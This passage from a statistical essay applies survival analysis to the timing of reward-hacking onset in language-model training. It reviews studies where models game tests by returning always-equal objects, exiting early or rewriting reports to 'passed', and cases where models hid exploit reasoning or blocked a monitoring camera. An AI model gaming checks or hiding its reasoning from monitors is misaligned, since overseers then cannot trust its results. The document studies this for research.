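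Onset is a doubtful measure of when a model discovers a hack, because hacks are already common by then. Wang and colleagues' repeats with other bonus sizes support this doubt. Bonus size cannot affect how often the untrained model produces the pattern, so it should make little difference to how soon the model discovers the hack. In the lexical setting on HealthBench, however, onset moved from step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 to step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. Each figure apparently comes from a single run, but the trend is what one would expect if, for much of the time before onset, training is making an already discovered hack more common.

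The odds ratios also suggest that the model produced all six shortcuts before step 60, including self-praise, which took another 400 steps to become common. Wang and colleagues calculate each ratio from the first 60 steps of a run, dividing the odds that a successful answer (one with an unbiased score above 0.5) contains the shortcut by the same odds for an unsuccessful answer. A finite ratio above zero normally requires the shortcut to have occurred in both groups. The inference would fail if the researchers had adjusted for zero counts, or if the answers matched the pattern without earning the bonus.

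### Testing the link with the odds ratio

Wang and colleagues report that onset comes later when the odds ratio is lower. They suggest, plausibly, that if self-praise occurs mostly in poor answers, lower quality scores partly cancel its bonus, so training reinforces it only weakly. This would slow amplification more than discovery.

Across the six hacked runs, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83. Random orderings of six values would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The ranges of the six onsets do not overlap, so the correlation is the same for all twelve pairs of thresholds. But it depends heavily on the two self-praise runs, which have much lower odds ratios and later onsets than the rest. Among the other four, the rank correlation is only −0.4.

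The repeats with other bonus sizes provide some evidence against the link. Hacking always began much later in the format setting than in the lexical setting, so format should have the lower odds ratio if the link held. It does with a bonus of 0.5 (0.86 versus 0.91), but it has the higher odds ratio with bonuses of 0.3 (0.88 versus 0.79) and 1.0 (0.95 versus 0.87). With the first 30 steps instead of the first 60, format has the higher odds ratio at all three bonus sizes.

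The 60-step window may create part of the correlation. Suppose that 40% of answers succeed and 5% contain the shortcut in the first half of the window, and that these figures rise to 60% and 15% in the second half. Even if the shortcut is unrelated to success within each half, pooling the halves gives an odds ratio of 1.25 because both figures rose. In a run with onset at step 68, the shortcut was probably already becoming more common before step 60, so an early onset can raise the odds ratio as well as result from a high one.

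### Keeping the unhacked runs in the comparison

The correlation also leaves out the two runs that never hacked, because they have no onset. A regression for censored times can include them. The *accelerated failure time model* assumes that each variable stretches or shortens the whole waiting time by some factor. With the odds ratio $x$ as the only variable, it is

$$\log T = a + bx + \sigma\varepsilon,$$

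where $\varepsilon$ is random variation, here with a standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ is its size. Raising the odds ratio by 0.1 multiplies the typical wait by $e^{0.1b}$. To estimate $a$, $b$ and $\sigma$, one looks for the values that make the data most probable. A run with a known onset contributes the probability density at that step, and a run still clean at step $c$ contributes $S(c)$, the probability of lasting that long. An interval-censored run would contribute $S(L)-S(R)$.

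For the six hacked runs alone, the estimate of $b$ is −3.3, so each 0.1 increase in the odds ratio shortens the time to onset by 28% (95% interval 8% to 43%). The predicted typical onset is step 474 at an odds ratio of 0.55 and step 109 at an odds ratio of 1.

Wang and colleagues list odds ratios only for the hacked runs, so we have to assume values for the other two to see how including them would change the estimate. Suppose both were still clean at step 500. If both had an odds ratio of 0.55, they would fit the pattern well, and the estimated effect would grow slightly, to 31%. If both had an odds ratio of 1, the effect would fall to 15%, and the standard error of $b$ would be about as large as $b$ itself, so the link could easily be due to chance. The researchers could calculate the two missing odds ratios from their existing logs, and we would learn more about the link from those than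 from the correlation.

Even with those numbers, eight runs would be too few for a firm conclusion. The model estimates three quantities from only six observed onsets, and the runs don't provide eight independent odds ratios, because the same four biases appear in both data sets. If chance differences between seeds were as large here as the 44% spread estimated for the coding runs, they could reorder the three earliest onsets, though they probably couldn't move self-praise from step 478 to step 100.

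Wang and colleagues suspect that the unhacked runs stayed that way because the shortcuts were too rare, since instruction-following tasks seldom call for a friendly closing and medical answers seldom have a rigid format. A rare shortcut could still have a high odds ratio if it occurs mainly in good answers. The regression would then need starting frequency as a second variable, and its effect would have to be estimated from the same eight runs.

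### Whether an unhacked run was at risk

Wang and colleagues expect that the two unhacked runs would have needed much longer training to exploit their biases. This treats the runs as right-censored, with a hazard that is low rather than zero. The generation test gives this view some support. When asked, Qwen3-4B produced the tone pattern almost every time and the format pattern in two thirds of attempts, so it was capable of producing both during training.

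The small-budget runs in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* are a different case. MONA is a training method that limits how far ahead an agent plans and rewards it based on the approval of an overseer who looks further ahead. The agent has to put a ball into a box on a 4×4 grid while a camera watches. It can cheat by blocking the camera, which lets it score twice. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the original agent cheated in 91.5% of cases. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

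The replication replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. Its best run also showed no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended in only 11.9% of cases. That run had a budget of 1,536 steps, which could be as few as 31 full-length episodes if a step means one move on the grid, as is usual in the software the replication used. An agent that rarely puts the ball in the box once is unlikely to block the camera and then score twice, which takes a sequence of correct moves.

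In survival terms, a run may not be at risk until the model becomes capable of the hack. Every clean step at risk counts as evidence of a low hazard. If one run stays clean for 500 steps and the hazard is constant, the exact 95% interval for the hazard extends up to 0.74% per step. If the model only became capable of the hack at step 400, only the last 100 steps count, and the upper limit is 3.7% per step. Including the first 400 steps would make the upper limit five times too low.

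One can avoid this by letting each run enter the risk set only when it meets a competence criterion, such as completing the intended task in 20% of rollouts. Statisticians call this *delayed entry*. A run that never meets the criterion contributes no steps at risk, which seems right for the replication's best run. The researcher should choose the criterion before training and make sure that a run can meet it without hacking. The ability to do the task is only a rough guide to the ability to hack, because some hacks are much easier than the task. Writing an empty `run_tests()` takes hardly any skill, so a coding model that solves no problems may be at risk from the first step.

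## Signals measured before hacking appears

Two runs of the same recipe can both be clean at step 100 even though one is about to start hacking. A survival curve for the recipe assigns both runs the same hazard, and so does a prediction made from the recipe before training, like SimHack's. Telling the runs apart requires measuring something in each while it is still clean, such as how often the model's reasoning mentions the tests. Three studies from 2026 report such signals. None fits a hazard model, but two use data fairly close to what such a model needs.

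### A regression with one row per step

*Discrete-time hazard regression* lets the hazard depend on a signal:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,h(t \mid x) = a(t) + b\,x(t).$$

The signal $x(t)$ is a *time-varying predictor* because its value can change from step to step. The baseline $a(t)$ describes how the hazard changes over training at a fixed value of the signal, and $b$ describes how strongly the hazard depends on the signal.

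To fit the model, one makes a table with a row for every step at which a run was at risk. Here are four rows for the ten invented runs from the worked example, with an invented signal, the share of rollouts whose reasoning mentions the tests:

| Run | Step | Signal before the step | Onset at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks at step 60 | 59 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Hacks at step 60 | 60 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Crashes at step 130 | 129 | 0.05 | 0 |
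| Crashes at step 130 | 130 | 0.05 | 0 |

The first run has 60 rows, ending in a 1, and the crashed run has 130 rows of zeros. The ten runs together give 2,045 rows with six ones. Ordinary logistic regression on this table estimates $a(t)$ and $b$.

The 60 rows from one run can be treated as 60 separate observations because each row's probability is already conditional on the run having been clean until then. Multiplying the row probabilities for the first run gives $(1-h(1))\cdots(1-h(59))\,h(60)$, which is the probability of an onset at exactly step 60. For the crashed run the product is $S(130)$, the correct contribution for a censored run. *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025) relies on the same equivalence to model when panel members first ignore a survey invitation.

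A signal used to predict onset at a given step has to be measured before that step. If the value for step 60 included rollouts from step 60, the regression would be predicting onset partly from the hacks that define it.

Suppose the hazard is 0.2% per step when the signal is 0, and $b = 5$. A signal of 0.4 then multiplies the odds of onset by $e^{2} = 7.4$ and raises the hazard to about 1.5%. If the signal stayed at 0.4 for 50 steps, the run would have a 52% chance of starting to hack in that time, compared with 10% at a signal of 0. The signal will probably change, so a forecast over many steps also requires forecasting the signal.

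The regression needs the baseline $a(t)$ because many quantities rise during training, and so does hacking. Without a baseline, almost any of these quantities would appear to predict onset, including the step number. If $a(t)$ can take a different value at every step, the regression estimates $b$ only by comparing runs at the same step. (Without a signal, this version reproduces the Kaplan-Meier estimate, as *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods* explains.) But with ten runs, only the six steps with an onset would contribute to this comparison, so a researcher would normally use a smooth baseline or one value per window instead.

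### Three scores that rise before hacking

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang trained seven open-weight models on programming-contest problems. The tests that set the reward were incomplete and had three loopholes. A model could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit before the tests ran, or change the test report to "passed".

At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same fixed set of solutions. For each solution, they asked the model whether it solves the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether there is a concrete way it could pass the tests while failing the task. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5.

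In the 14B Qwen model, the score for the first question passed the onset threshold of 0.25 at about step 27, the second at step 47 and the third at step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164. This order is reported only for the 14B model, and the other models have only end-of-training values.

The first score, "correctness self-assessment", measures whether the model gives a clear verdict with reasons, not whether the verdict is correct. At step 40, when this score had already passed its threshold, the model still treated 82% of the hacked solutions as correct in its reasoning. By step 200, the figure had fallen to 14%.

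For forecasting, Beigi and colleagues combine the three scores into the share of known hacks on which all three answers score at least 4. They sorted 200 checkpoints from before onset by this combined score and by the current hack rate, and looked at the average hack rate 20 steps later:

| Hack rate now | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| In between | 12% | 31% | 56% |
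| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

The score provides information beyond the current hack rate. On average, checkpoints with a high score but almost no hacking were hacking more 20 steps later than checkpoints with a low score that were already hacking noticeably.

A hazard model would count how many of the runs had their onset within those 20 steps, which an average of 37% doesn't show. Every such run could reach 37%, or half of them could reach 65% while the rest stay below 10%.

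The comparison also holds the current hack rate fixed but not the training step. Averaged over runs, the combined score passes 0.35 at about step 124, 40 steps before onset. If the runs all follow a similar course, the reported finding that onset is about 40 steps away when the score is 0.35 only restates this average, and a step counter would forecast onset equally well. Testing whether the score adds anything requires comparing runs with different scores at the same step, as $a(t)$ does.

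Such a comparison would be more convincing with more runs, but Beigi and colleagues do not report how many they had. If all 200 checkpoints came from runs of the 14B model with onset near step 164, there would be about 6 runs with evaluations every 5 steps, or about 24 with evaluations every 20 steps.

A further experiment suggests that the score measures the ability to hack more than the risk of hacking. At step 180, with 40% of rollouts hacking, the researchers switched a copy of the run to a correct reward. Its hack rate fell to 3%, but the combined score stayed at about 0.73, so the value of $b$ depends on whether the loopholes are open. When the researchers brought the loopholes back 80 steps later, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The value of $b$ probably also differs between models, since Llama 3 8B Instruct ended with a higher score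 than the 14B Qwen model (0.82 against 0.78) but a lower hack rate (48% against 65%).

Similar signals in the model's internal activations crossed their thresholds slightly earlier, at steps 22, 43 and 96. But the researchers derived the activation directions for these signals from the checkpoint at step 200, which is after onset. Someone monitoring a new run would have to use directions from an earlier run, which may not carry over. The question-based score has a milder form of the same problem, since it requires a collection of known hacks.

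### Predicting a hack on a single prompt

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) fits a logistic model that looks much more like a hazard regression. It trains models of roughly GPT-2 size against a learned reward model that stands in for human preferences, then compares their answers to 64 prompts at successive checkpoints. A change from one checkpoint to the next counts as reward hacking if the learned reward rises while the score from an outside judge, a Claude model, falls.

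The 61 checkpoint records yield 31 transitions between checkpoints, and only four of these are hacks, too few for a regression. There are 1,920 transitions at the level of single prompts, and 127 of them are hacks. The logistic model predicts hacks from measurements at the earlier checkpoint, including the previous reward, the judges' scores, the length of the answer and the distance from the original model. Its ROC-AUC is 0.821, so a randomly chosen hack gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-hack 82% of the time. The published precision and recall imply that the model flagged about 180 of the 576 test transitions and caught 30 of the 38 hacks.

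Each row has a yes-or-no outcome and predictors from before it, as in a hazard model. But a row describes one prompt between two checkpoints, so the result is about the risk that an answer gets worse in a particular way, not the risk that a run begins hacking. The rows for a prompt also continue after its first hacking transition, and 38 of the 64 prompts had more than one, including one with five. The listed predictors leave out the training step, so there is no baseline $a(t)$, and the transitions cover different numbers of steps.

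Part of the predictive power may have little to do with hacking. The strongest predictor in the logistic model is a high previous judge score, and a low previous reward also raises the predicted risk. Judge scores that are unusually high by chance tend to fall the next time, and unusually low rewards tend to rise. A fall in judge score combined with a rise in reward counts as a hack, even if nothing systematic has changed. An answer that already has the judge's minimum score of 1 cannot fall further, so it cannot count as a hack.

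Hacking rates also differed greatly between training settings, from 14.5% of transitions under aggressive training to none of 512 under the reference settings. Ranking transitions by their setting's overall hacking rate alone would give a ROC-AUC of about 0.75. The predictive model did not receive the setting as a predictor, but distance from the original model could partly reveal it.

Abahana split the rows at random, so the same prompts and training runs appear in both the training and test data, and says the result does not show transfer to new prompts or runs. Holding out whole runs would be a stricter test, and the study lists that kind of split as future work, along with a comparison against hazard models.

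### Accidental exploits before deliberate ones

Both studies leave open what the first hacks look like when they are still very rare. EleutherAI examined this in *Early Indicators of Reward Hacking via Reasoning Interpolation* (2026), using OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b. The group trained the model only by supervised fine-tuning on examples of exploits, so it received no reward for finding them. In an earlier attempt with reinforcement learning, which EleutherAI reported in *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models learned to hack only very slowly unless explicitly asked to look for hacks.

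The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on some types of exploit and tested it on others. Over the saved checkpoints, the exploit rate on the test problems rose from 0.03% to 61%. They then searched the reasoning that preceded successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass":

| Checkpoint | Exploit rate | Exploits searched | Without any exploit word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 4 | 75% |
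| 15 | 0.45% | 56 | 62.5% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 192 | 16.7% |

EleutherAI describes the early exploits as looking "accidental", because ordinary reasoning happened to end in code that the checker wrongly accepted. Most of the later exploits looked deliberate. Three out of four is weak evidence by itself (the exact 95% interval is 19% to 99%), but the fall from 62.5% to 16.7% is large.

If the searched exploits are representative of their checkpoints, accidental exploits (those without such words) rose from about 0.3% of all answers at checkpoint 15 to 1.1% at checkpoint 44, while deliberate exploits (those with them) rose from about 0.2% to 5.5%.

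"Accidental" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. Every problem came with a hint that gave enough information to carry out the exploit, and some hints were presented as clarifications of how the evaluation worked. A model that followed such a hint would exploit the checker without writing anything about cheating. A model could also plan an exploit without using any of the searched words. Beigi and colleagues found that about a third of the exploit reasoning they could elicit with direct questions was missing from the model's written reasoning.

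Their own reinforcement learning experiment points in the same direction, though. In one example, the model at step 40 returned an object that compares as equal to anything, and described this in its reasoning as a correct solution. At step 140 it gave the same answer but wrote that the object did not solve the problem and that the tests would accept it anyway.

An accidental exploit earns the same reward as a planned one, so a model can discover an exploit before there is any exploit reasoning to detect. A monitor that searches for such reasoning would mostly pick up the later amplification. EleutherAI ran into a version of this problem when estimating exploit rates too low to measure directly. The researchers started the model's reasoning with a few words from a copy trained to exploit, counted how often exploits followed, and corrected for how improbable those opening words were. At the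 first checkpoint the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. The researchers' explanation is that most early exploits did not begin with that sort of reasoning.

The trend in these estimates was more useful than their level. Over the first few checkpoints, the trend perfectly separated the six cases where the exploit rate later exceeded 10% from the ten where it did not. But the researchers caution that eight of those ten came from models that had never been trained on exploits. The exploit-trained model had six positive cases and two negative ones, which a random ranking would separate perfectly, in the right direction, one time in 28. The test also predicts only whether an exploit type will become common and gives no estimate of when.

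Models that are more capable at the start of training may discover hacks differently. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that older systems usually found hacks by accident, whereas recent ones often reason about how they will be evaluated. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that a model that has hacked once in a sequence of games almost always does so again, which is unlikely to be chance. That evidence comes from finished models, so it does not show how they first came to hack during training. According to OpenAI, training checkpoints of several frontier models also reason about what the grader will reward, without any special prompting. This reasoning could serve as a signal $x(t)$ if it differs between runs, but if it is present in every run from the first step, it cannot distinguish the runs that will hack soon from those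 that will not.

### Signals that need time to appear

It is misleading to test whether a signal predicted hacking by sorting finished runs into those that showed the signal before hacking and those that never did. The comparison is biased because a run that begins hacking at step 60 has had only 60 steps in which to show the signal, while a run that stays clean to step 400 has had 400. Runs that hack late are therefore more likely to end up in the group with the signal.

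Medical statisticians call this *immortal-time bias*. *Early objective response to avelumab treatment is associated with improved overall survival* explains that cancer patients whose tumours respond to a drug must have lived at least until the response, while the other patients need not have lived that long. *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine* cites a review in which nearly 40% of the cancer-database studies at risk of this bias had not adjusted for it.

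Suppose that, in the ten invented runs, a signal appears right after step 100 in four of the seven that are still clean. The four are the runs with onsets at steps 120 and 210 and two of the three that last to step 400. The three runs that hacked at steps 60, 85 and 90 did so before the signal could appear.

| Comparison | With signal | Without signal |
|---|---|---|
| Clean at step 400, all ten runs | 0.50 | 0.25 |
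| Clean at step 400, among runs clean at step 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hazard per step, whole runs sorted by signal | 0.18% | 0.44% |
| Hazard per step, each step sorted by signal | 0.27% | 0.30% |

In the first row, the signal appears to double the share of runs that stay clean. The second row uses *landmark analysis*, in which the researcher picks a step (here 100), excludes runs that have already hacked or been censored, and groups the rest by whether they show the signal at that step. Both groups have identical Kaplan-Meier estimates from then on, so the signal no longer appears protective.

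The last two rows show the other correction, the time-varying predictor from the regression above. Sorting whole runs counts the first 100 steps of each of four runs as steps with the signal, even though it had not yet appeared. Counting those 400 run-steps as steps without the signal makes the two hazards nearly equal.

This bias is particularly harmful for an early-warning signal because it makes the signal look safer than it is. In this example, it lowers the hazard ratio from 0.9 to 0.4. A distortion of that size could make a signal that really doubles the hazard look harmless.

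Landmark analysis directly counts how many runs that are clean at step 100 and have a strong signal begin hacking by step 150, without modeling how the signal will develop. However, it ignores three of the six onsets here, and its result applies only to runs still clean at step 100. A run that first shows the signal at step 110 would also stay in the group without it. The researcher should choose the landmark before looking at the onsets, and could repeat the analysis at several steps to see whether the signal is more informative early or late.

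### Many checkpoints from a few runs

The 2,045 rows from the ten runs contain only six onsets, so the estimated hazard ratio is imprecise. In the last row of the table above, the hazard with the signal is 0.9 times the hazard without it, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.16 to 4.9. Extending the clean runs by another thousand steps would add thousands of rows without an onset and hardly narrow the interval unless some of those runs began hacking.

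Hazard regression takes this into account, as long as the model captures the relevant differences between runs, but analyses that treat checkpoints as independent measurements of a hack rate do not. Suppose there are four runs with 50 checkpoints each. The signal is high throughout two of the runs, and the hack rate 20 steps after each checkpoint is always 20% in one and always 60% in the other. The signal is low throughout the other two runs, where the hack rate is always 5% in one and always 15% in the other. The average difference between high and low is 30 percentage points. Treating the data as 200 independent checkpoints gives a standard error of about 2 points for this difference, which makes the signal look extremely reliable. The standard error is about 21 points if the data are treated as four runs, so the difference could easily be chance.

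The remedy is to resample whole runs, as in the optimiser study from the opening section. The researcher draws four runs at random from the four, allowing repeats, keeps all 50 checkpoints from each run drawn, and recalculates the difference. The spread of the differences over many draws estimates the uncertainty. But with only four runs, one draw in eight contains either no run with a high signal or no run with a low one, so the difference can't be calculated.

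If the runs come from several recipes, runs that share a recipe may also resemble each other. *Geographic remoteness, area-level socioeconomic disadvantage and inequalities in colorectal cancer survival* accounts for a similar grouping of patients by area by adding a term for each area to a discrete-time hazard model. A term for each recipe would account for the grouping of training runs. To test whether a signal works under a new recipe, the researcher would have to hold out all runs of one recipe at a time.

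## Delayed generalization as a comparison case with full censoring

A neural network can fit its training data perfectly while doing no better than chance on new examples, and then, after much more training, learn to handle the new examples too. Researchers call this *grokking*. It has nothing to do with rewards or loopholes, but it raises the same statistical problem as hacking, because it is often abrupt, its timing varies between seeds, and some runs end without it. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a tiny language model on addition modulo 10 with ten seeds, and the jump in accuracy came anywhere from about epoch 320 to epoch 760. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

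The networks in these experiments are small enough that researchers can train hundreds of them, and some have begun to report the runs that never generalized. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026), for example, includes an analysis that treats these runs as right-censored instead of recording the last checkpoint as their generalization time.

### Eight crossings in 25 runs

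In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) ran 960 training runs of small transformers on modular arithmetic. In the main task, the network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output their sum modulo 113. It trains on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and is tested on the other 70%. Each epoch is one training step, a single update on all the training pairs.

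The researchers checked test accuracy at epoch 1 and, in nearly all experiments, every 200 epochs after that. The event is the first check with accuracy above 95%, and runs that have not reached it by epoch 50,000 are censored there. The spacing makes each crossing time uncertain by up to 200 epochs, which matters more for a crossing at epoch 800 than for one at epoch 37,000.

One part of the study compares a baseline network with a modified one that rescales its internal vectors to length one, among other changes. Each version has 25 one-layer runs, one for each combination of five random data splits and five seeds.

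| One-layer network | Crossed by 50,000 | Mean among runs that crossed | Restricted mean to 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 of 25 | 37,350 | 45,952 |
| Modified | 25 of 25 | 768 | 768 |

The restricted mean, which averages the time before crossing up to a fixed limit, uses all 25 baseline runs:

$$\frac{8 \times 37{,}350 + 17 \times 50{,}000}{25} = 45{,}952.$$

The mean of 37,350 makes the baseline look faster than it is because it leaves out the 17 slowest runs, just as the mean onset of the hacked runs did in the worked example. The median is above 50,000.

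The two restricted means differ by 45,184 epochs, with a 95% interval of 39,480 to 49,128. Hampton and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling the data splits and the seeds separately, because runs that share a split or a seed are not independent. They also plotted the share of runs that had not yet crossed at each epoch. Because every run lasted to the same limit, that plot is the Kaplan-Meier curve.

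Leaving out censored runs reverses the ranking of two other versions of the network, which differ only in whether the output scores are multiplied by 1 or by 10. With a factor of 1, nine of ten runs crossed, at a mean of 911 epochs. With a factor of 10, all ten crossed, at a mean of 1,240. When the censored run is included, the first version's restricted mean is 5,820, compared with 1,240 for the second, and that one run contributes 5,000 of the 5,820. The comparison depends heavily on the limit. With a limit of 4,000 epochs, the restricted means would be nearly equal, at about 1,220 and 1,240.

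### Crossing, staying above and ending above

All 50 of the two-layer runs crossed the threshold, but many did not stay above it.

| Two-layer network | Baseline | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed 95% | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Mean epoch of first crossing | 18,368 | 1,608 |
| Later fell back to 95% or below | 22 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Above 95% at epoch 50,000 | 23 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

The modified network crossed sooner and fell back less often, even though it had more time to fall back (about 48,400 epochs after the average crossing, compared with 31,600 for the baseline). But 20 of the 22 baseline runs that fell back had recovered by the end, compared with two of the seven modified runs that did, so the baseline finished ahead.

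That last difference is small. When the runs are paired by split and seed, in four pairs only the baseline run ended above the threshold, and in one pair only the modified run did. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 38% of the time. Hampton and colleagues also did not decide to analyse relapses until they had seen the results. They recommend that future studies preregister both first crossing and a sustained or final outcome.

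Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, found a clearer reversal. Muon is a training algorithm that repeats an approximation step five times for each update. A simplified version with one repetition reached 95% accuracy at step 1,395 on average, compared with 1,750 for the standard version. But in six of the simplified version's eight runs, accuracy later collapsed, in some cases below 40%. If the event is instead the step after which accuracy stays at or above 95% for the rest of training, the simplified version took 3,800 steps and the standard one still took 1,750.

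Under this definition of sustained success, the result depends on how long training continues, because any later dip below the threshold makes the recorded step later. In a separate set of runs at the same learning rate, standard Muon first crossed the threshold at step 1,856 on average but stayed above it only from step 4,744. Wang does not explain why these results differ from the main experiment, but longer runs could be the reason.

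Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, avoid this by recording a run's time as the first of five consecutive evaluations at or above 95% accuracy. *Second-Order Muon Done Right* (2026) applies the same rule at 99%. Both studies treat a later loss of accuracy as a separate event, so it doesn't change the recorded time. In Janati and colleagues' experiments, all nine Muon settings met the criterion and later lost accuracy.

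Hacking can also recede after onset. Suppose hacks pass half of all rollouts at step 80, fall to 20% by step 150, and make up 10% when training ends at step 400. The onset is step 80, but the final model rarely hacks. The first crossing is useful for deciding when to start monitoring, but anyone planning to deploy the final model needs its state at the end, which is analyzed as a proportion of runs and involves no waiting time. A third possible outcome is sustained hacking, such as five consecutive evaluations above one half, which excludes brief spikes. Because two recipes can rank differently on these outcomes, researchers should name their main outcome before training. They also need to continue some runs past onset to see whether the hacking lasts.

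### Rules for unresolved runs

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, looked for the model size at which grokking becomes consistent, meaning that it happens under all ten seeds. They trained transformers of many sizes on division modulo various primes. The delay in a run is the number of epochs between reaching 99% accuracy on the training data and 98% on the test data. Their rules cover runs in which one of these never happened:

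- If test accuracy reaches its threshold and training accuracy does not, the delay is zero.
- If test accuracy does not reach its threshold within the budget, the run is right-censored. It counts neither as delayed generalization nor as a delay of zero.
- A combination of size and prime counts as consistent grokking only if all ten seeds have an observed positive delay. One observed delay of zero rules it out, even if other seeds are unresolved.

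Of 17,360 runs, 370 were unresolved, spread over 102 combinations. In 101 of those combinations, another seed had a delay of zero, so the classification was known anyway. Unresolved runs would have affected averages much more. When Song and Ye used the mean or median delay instead of the minimum in their main comparison, they could not determine where grokking begins for any of the ten primes.

They were less careful with a second quantity, the time a model needs to memorize random labels. The averages for this time leave out 1,076 censored runs, almost a quarter of the total. Judging from the counts, 1,050 of those runs come from 105 combinations in which no run finished, and only 26 belong to combinations that have an average. The averages are therefore only slightly too low, but the curve fitted to them does not cover the slowest cases, and applying it to those cases would be extrapolation.

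### Keeping only runs with a clear transition

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, studied the effect of briefly changing the weight decay, a steady pull of all parameters towards zero, while test accuracy is still at chance. They needed runs in which test accuracy stayed flat for a long time and then rose sharply. They trained 1,000 networks for 10,000 epochs to judge whether two numbers have the same parity. Only 177 ended with a test accuracy of at least 95%. Of these, 105 took at least 5,000 epochs to go from fitting the training data to 60% test accuracy, and under 1,000 epochs to go from 55% to 75%. They analysed the first 30 of the 105 in order of seed. In a second task, 24 of 508 runs met a similar but stricter standard.

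The selection suits their question, because they compare each run with altered copies of itself. But the timing of the selected runs is weak evidence of how long an ordinary run takes to generalize, since the criteria exclude every run that generalized quickly and every run that had not generalized by the end.

Selecting only runs that generalize within a fixed window can make a constant hazard appear to rise steeply. Suppose the hazard of generalizing is constant at 0.00195% per epoch, so that 17.7% of runs generalize within 10,000 epochs. If training never stopped, the average wait over all runs would be about 51,000 epochs. Among runs that generalize between epochs 5,000 and 10,000, the average is about 7,500. The apparent hazard in this group is zero until epoch 5,000, then jumps to 0.02% per epoch and reaches 0.2% by epoch 9,500, because every selected run has to generalize before epoch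 10,000.

Lin and Wang report how many runs they screened, so readers can at least see how unusual the selected ones are. Milder selection is easy to overlook. For example, *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) limits its timing tests to runs with a final accuracy of at least 95%, which would exclude a run that crossed the threshold and later fell below it.

A study that keeps its censored runs is more informative about the hazard. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits an accelerated failure time model, the kind of regression discussed for the judge biases, to all 356 of its runs, including 59 censored ones. The estimated hazard rises by about 32% with each doubling of training time. The paper links this rise to networks speeding up once their transition has begun. That is possible, but a rising hazard only means that runs still below the threshold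 become more likely to cross it, which could happen without any such acceleration.

Hacking studies could introduce the same distortion by analysing only runs with a sharp jump from almost no hacks to almost all. That selection would exclude runs that level off at 20% or 40%, like some in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, and make hacking seem inevitable and sudden.

### What a hacking experiment should report

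The one-layer baseline of Hampton and colleagues is a good template, because nearly everything needed to interpret its timing is in the paper.

| Item | In the grokking baseline | In a hacking experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Event rule | First check above 95% test accuracy | Share of hacks required, for how long, and how hacks are detected |
| Evaluation spacing | 200 epochs | Steps between checks, and rollouts per check |
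| Last step | 50,000 for every run | Planned and actual last step of each run |
| Runs at risk | 25 at the start, 17 at the end | Number still clean and under observation at several steps |
| Events | 8 | Number of onsets, separately for each recipe |
| Stopping reasons | Planned limit for all 17 clean runs | Planned limit, crash, or a decision by the researcher |
| Per-run times | In a private repository, access on request | One onset or censoring step per run, published |

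As with the coding runs, per-run times are the most useful data. The count, mean and limit were enough to check the baseline's restricted mean only because all 17 censored runs ended at the same step.

Why a run was stopped matters more for reward hacking than for grokking. Researchers have good reason to end a run that is about to start reward hacking, and doing so violates independent censoring. They have little reason to end a run just before it groks.

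The report should also describe the numerical environment. In Ootani's experiments, for 49 of 300 seeds, changing only the number of processor threads changed whether the run grokked, but it did not detectably change the overall rate of grokking. Single runs seemed to show effects of thread count and GPU use, but these disappeared when Ootani compared many seeds.

### A fixed test set and an imperfect detector

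The analogy is weakest in how the event is measured. In modular arithmetic, the test set is fixed and every correct answer is known, so each check gives the exact test accuracy. Identifying reward hacking requires a detector, which may catch only the exploits its designers thought of.

Missing some instances of a known exploit does limited damage. A detector that catches 80% of hacks flags half of all rollouts when the true share is 62.5%. At the growth rate estimated for the keyword "Copper", this delays the recorded onset by only four steps. But a detector that catches 40% of hacks can never flag more than 40% of rollouts, so a run would count as clean even if every rollout were a hack. The same happens when a model finds an exploit that the detector does not cover. In both cases, the run is recorded as right-censored although onset has already happened, and no survival method can correct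 this from the recorded times.

A fall in the measured share of hacks is ambiguous for the same reason, since the model may have stopped hacking or may have moved to an exploit that the detector misses. By contrast, a grokked network that drops below 95% test accuracy really is getting more test pairs wrong. Researchers who save the rollouts can rescore them when they learn of a new exploit, and correct both the onset steps and the list of censored runs.

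## What the shape of the hazard says about how exploits are found

With enough runs of one training recipe, a researcher could estimate the hazard well enough to see whether it rises, falls or stays level. Its shape is evidence about how runs come to hack, since a blind search for the exploit, a series of required stages, slow growth after discovery and lasting differences between runs each produce a different hazard. This evidence is limited because several mechanisms can produce the same shape. A few targeted experiments would distinguish the mechanisms better than a precise hazard curve would.

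### A constant hazard from memoryless search

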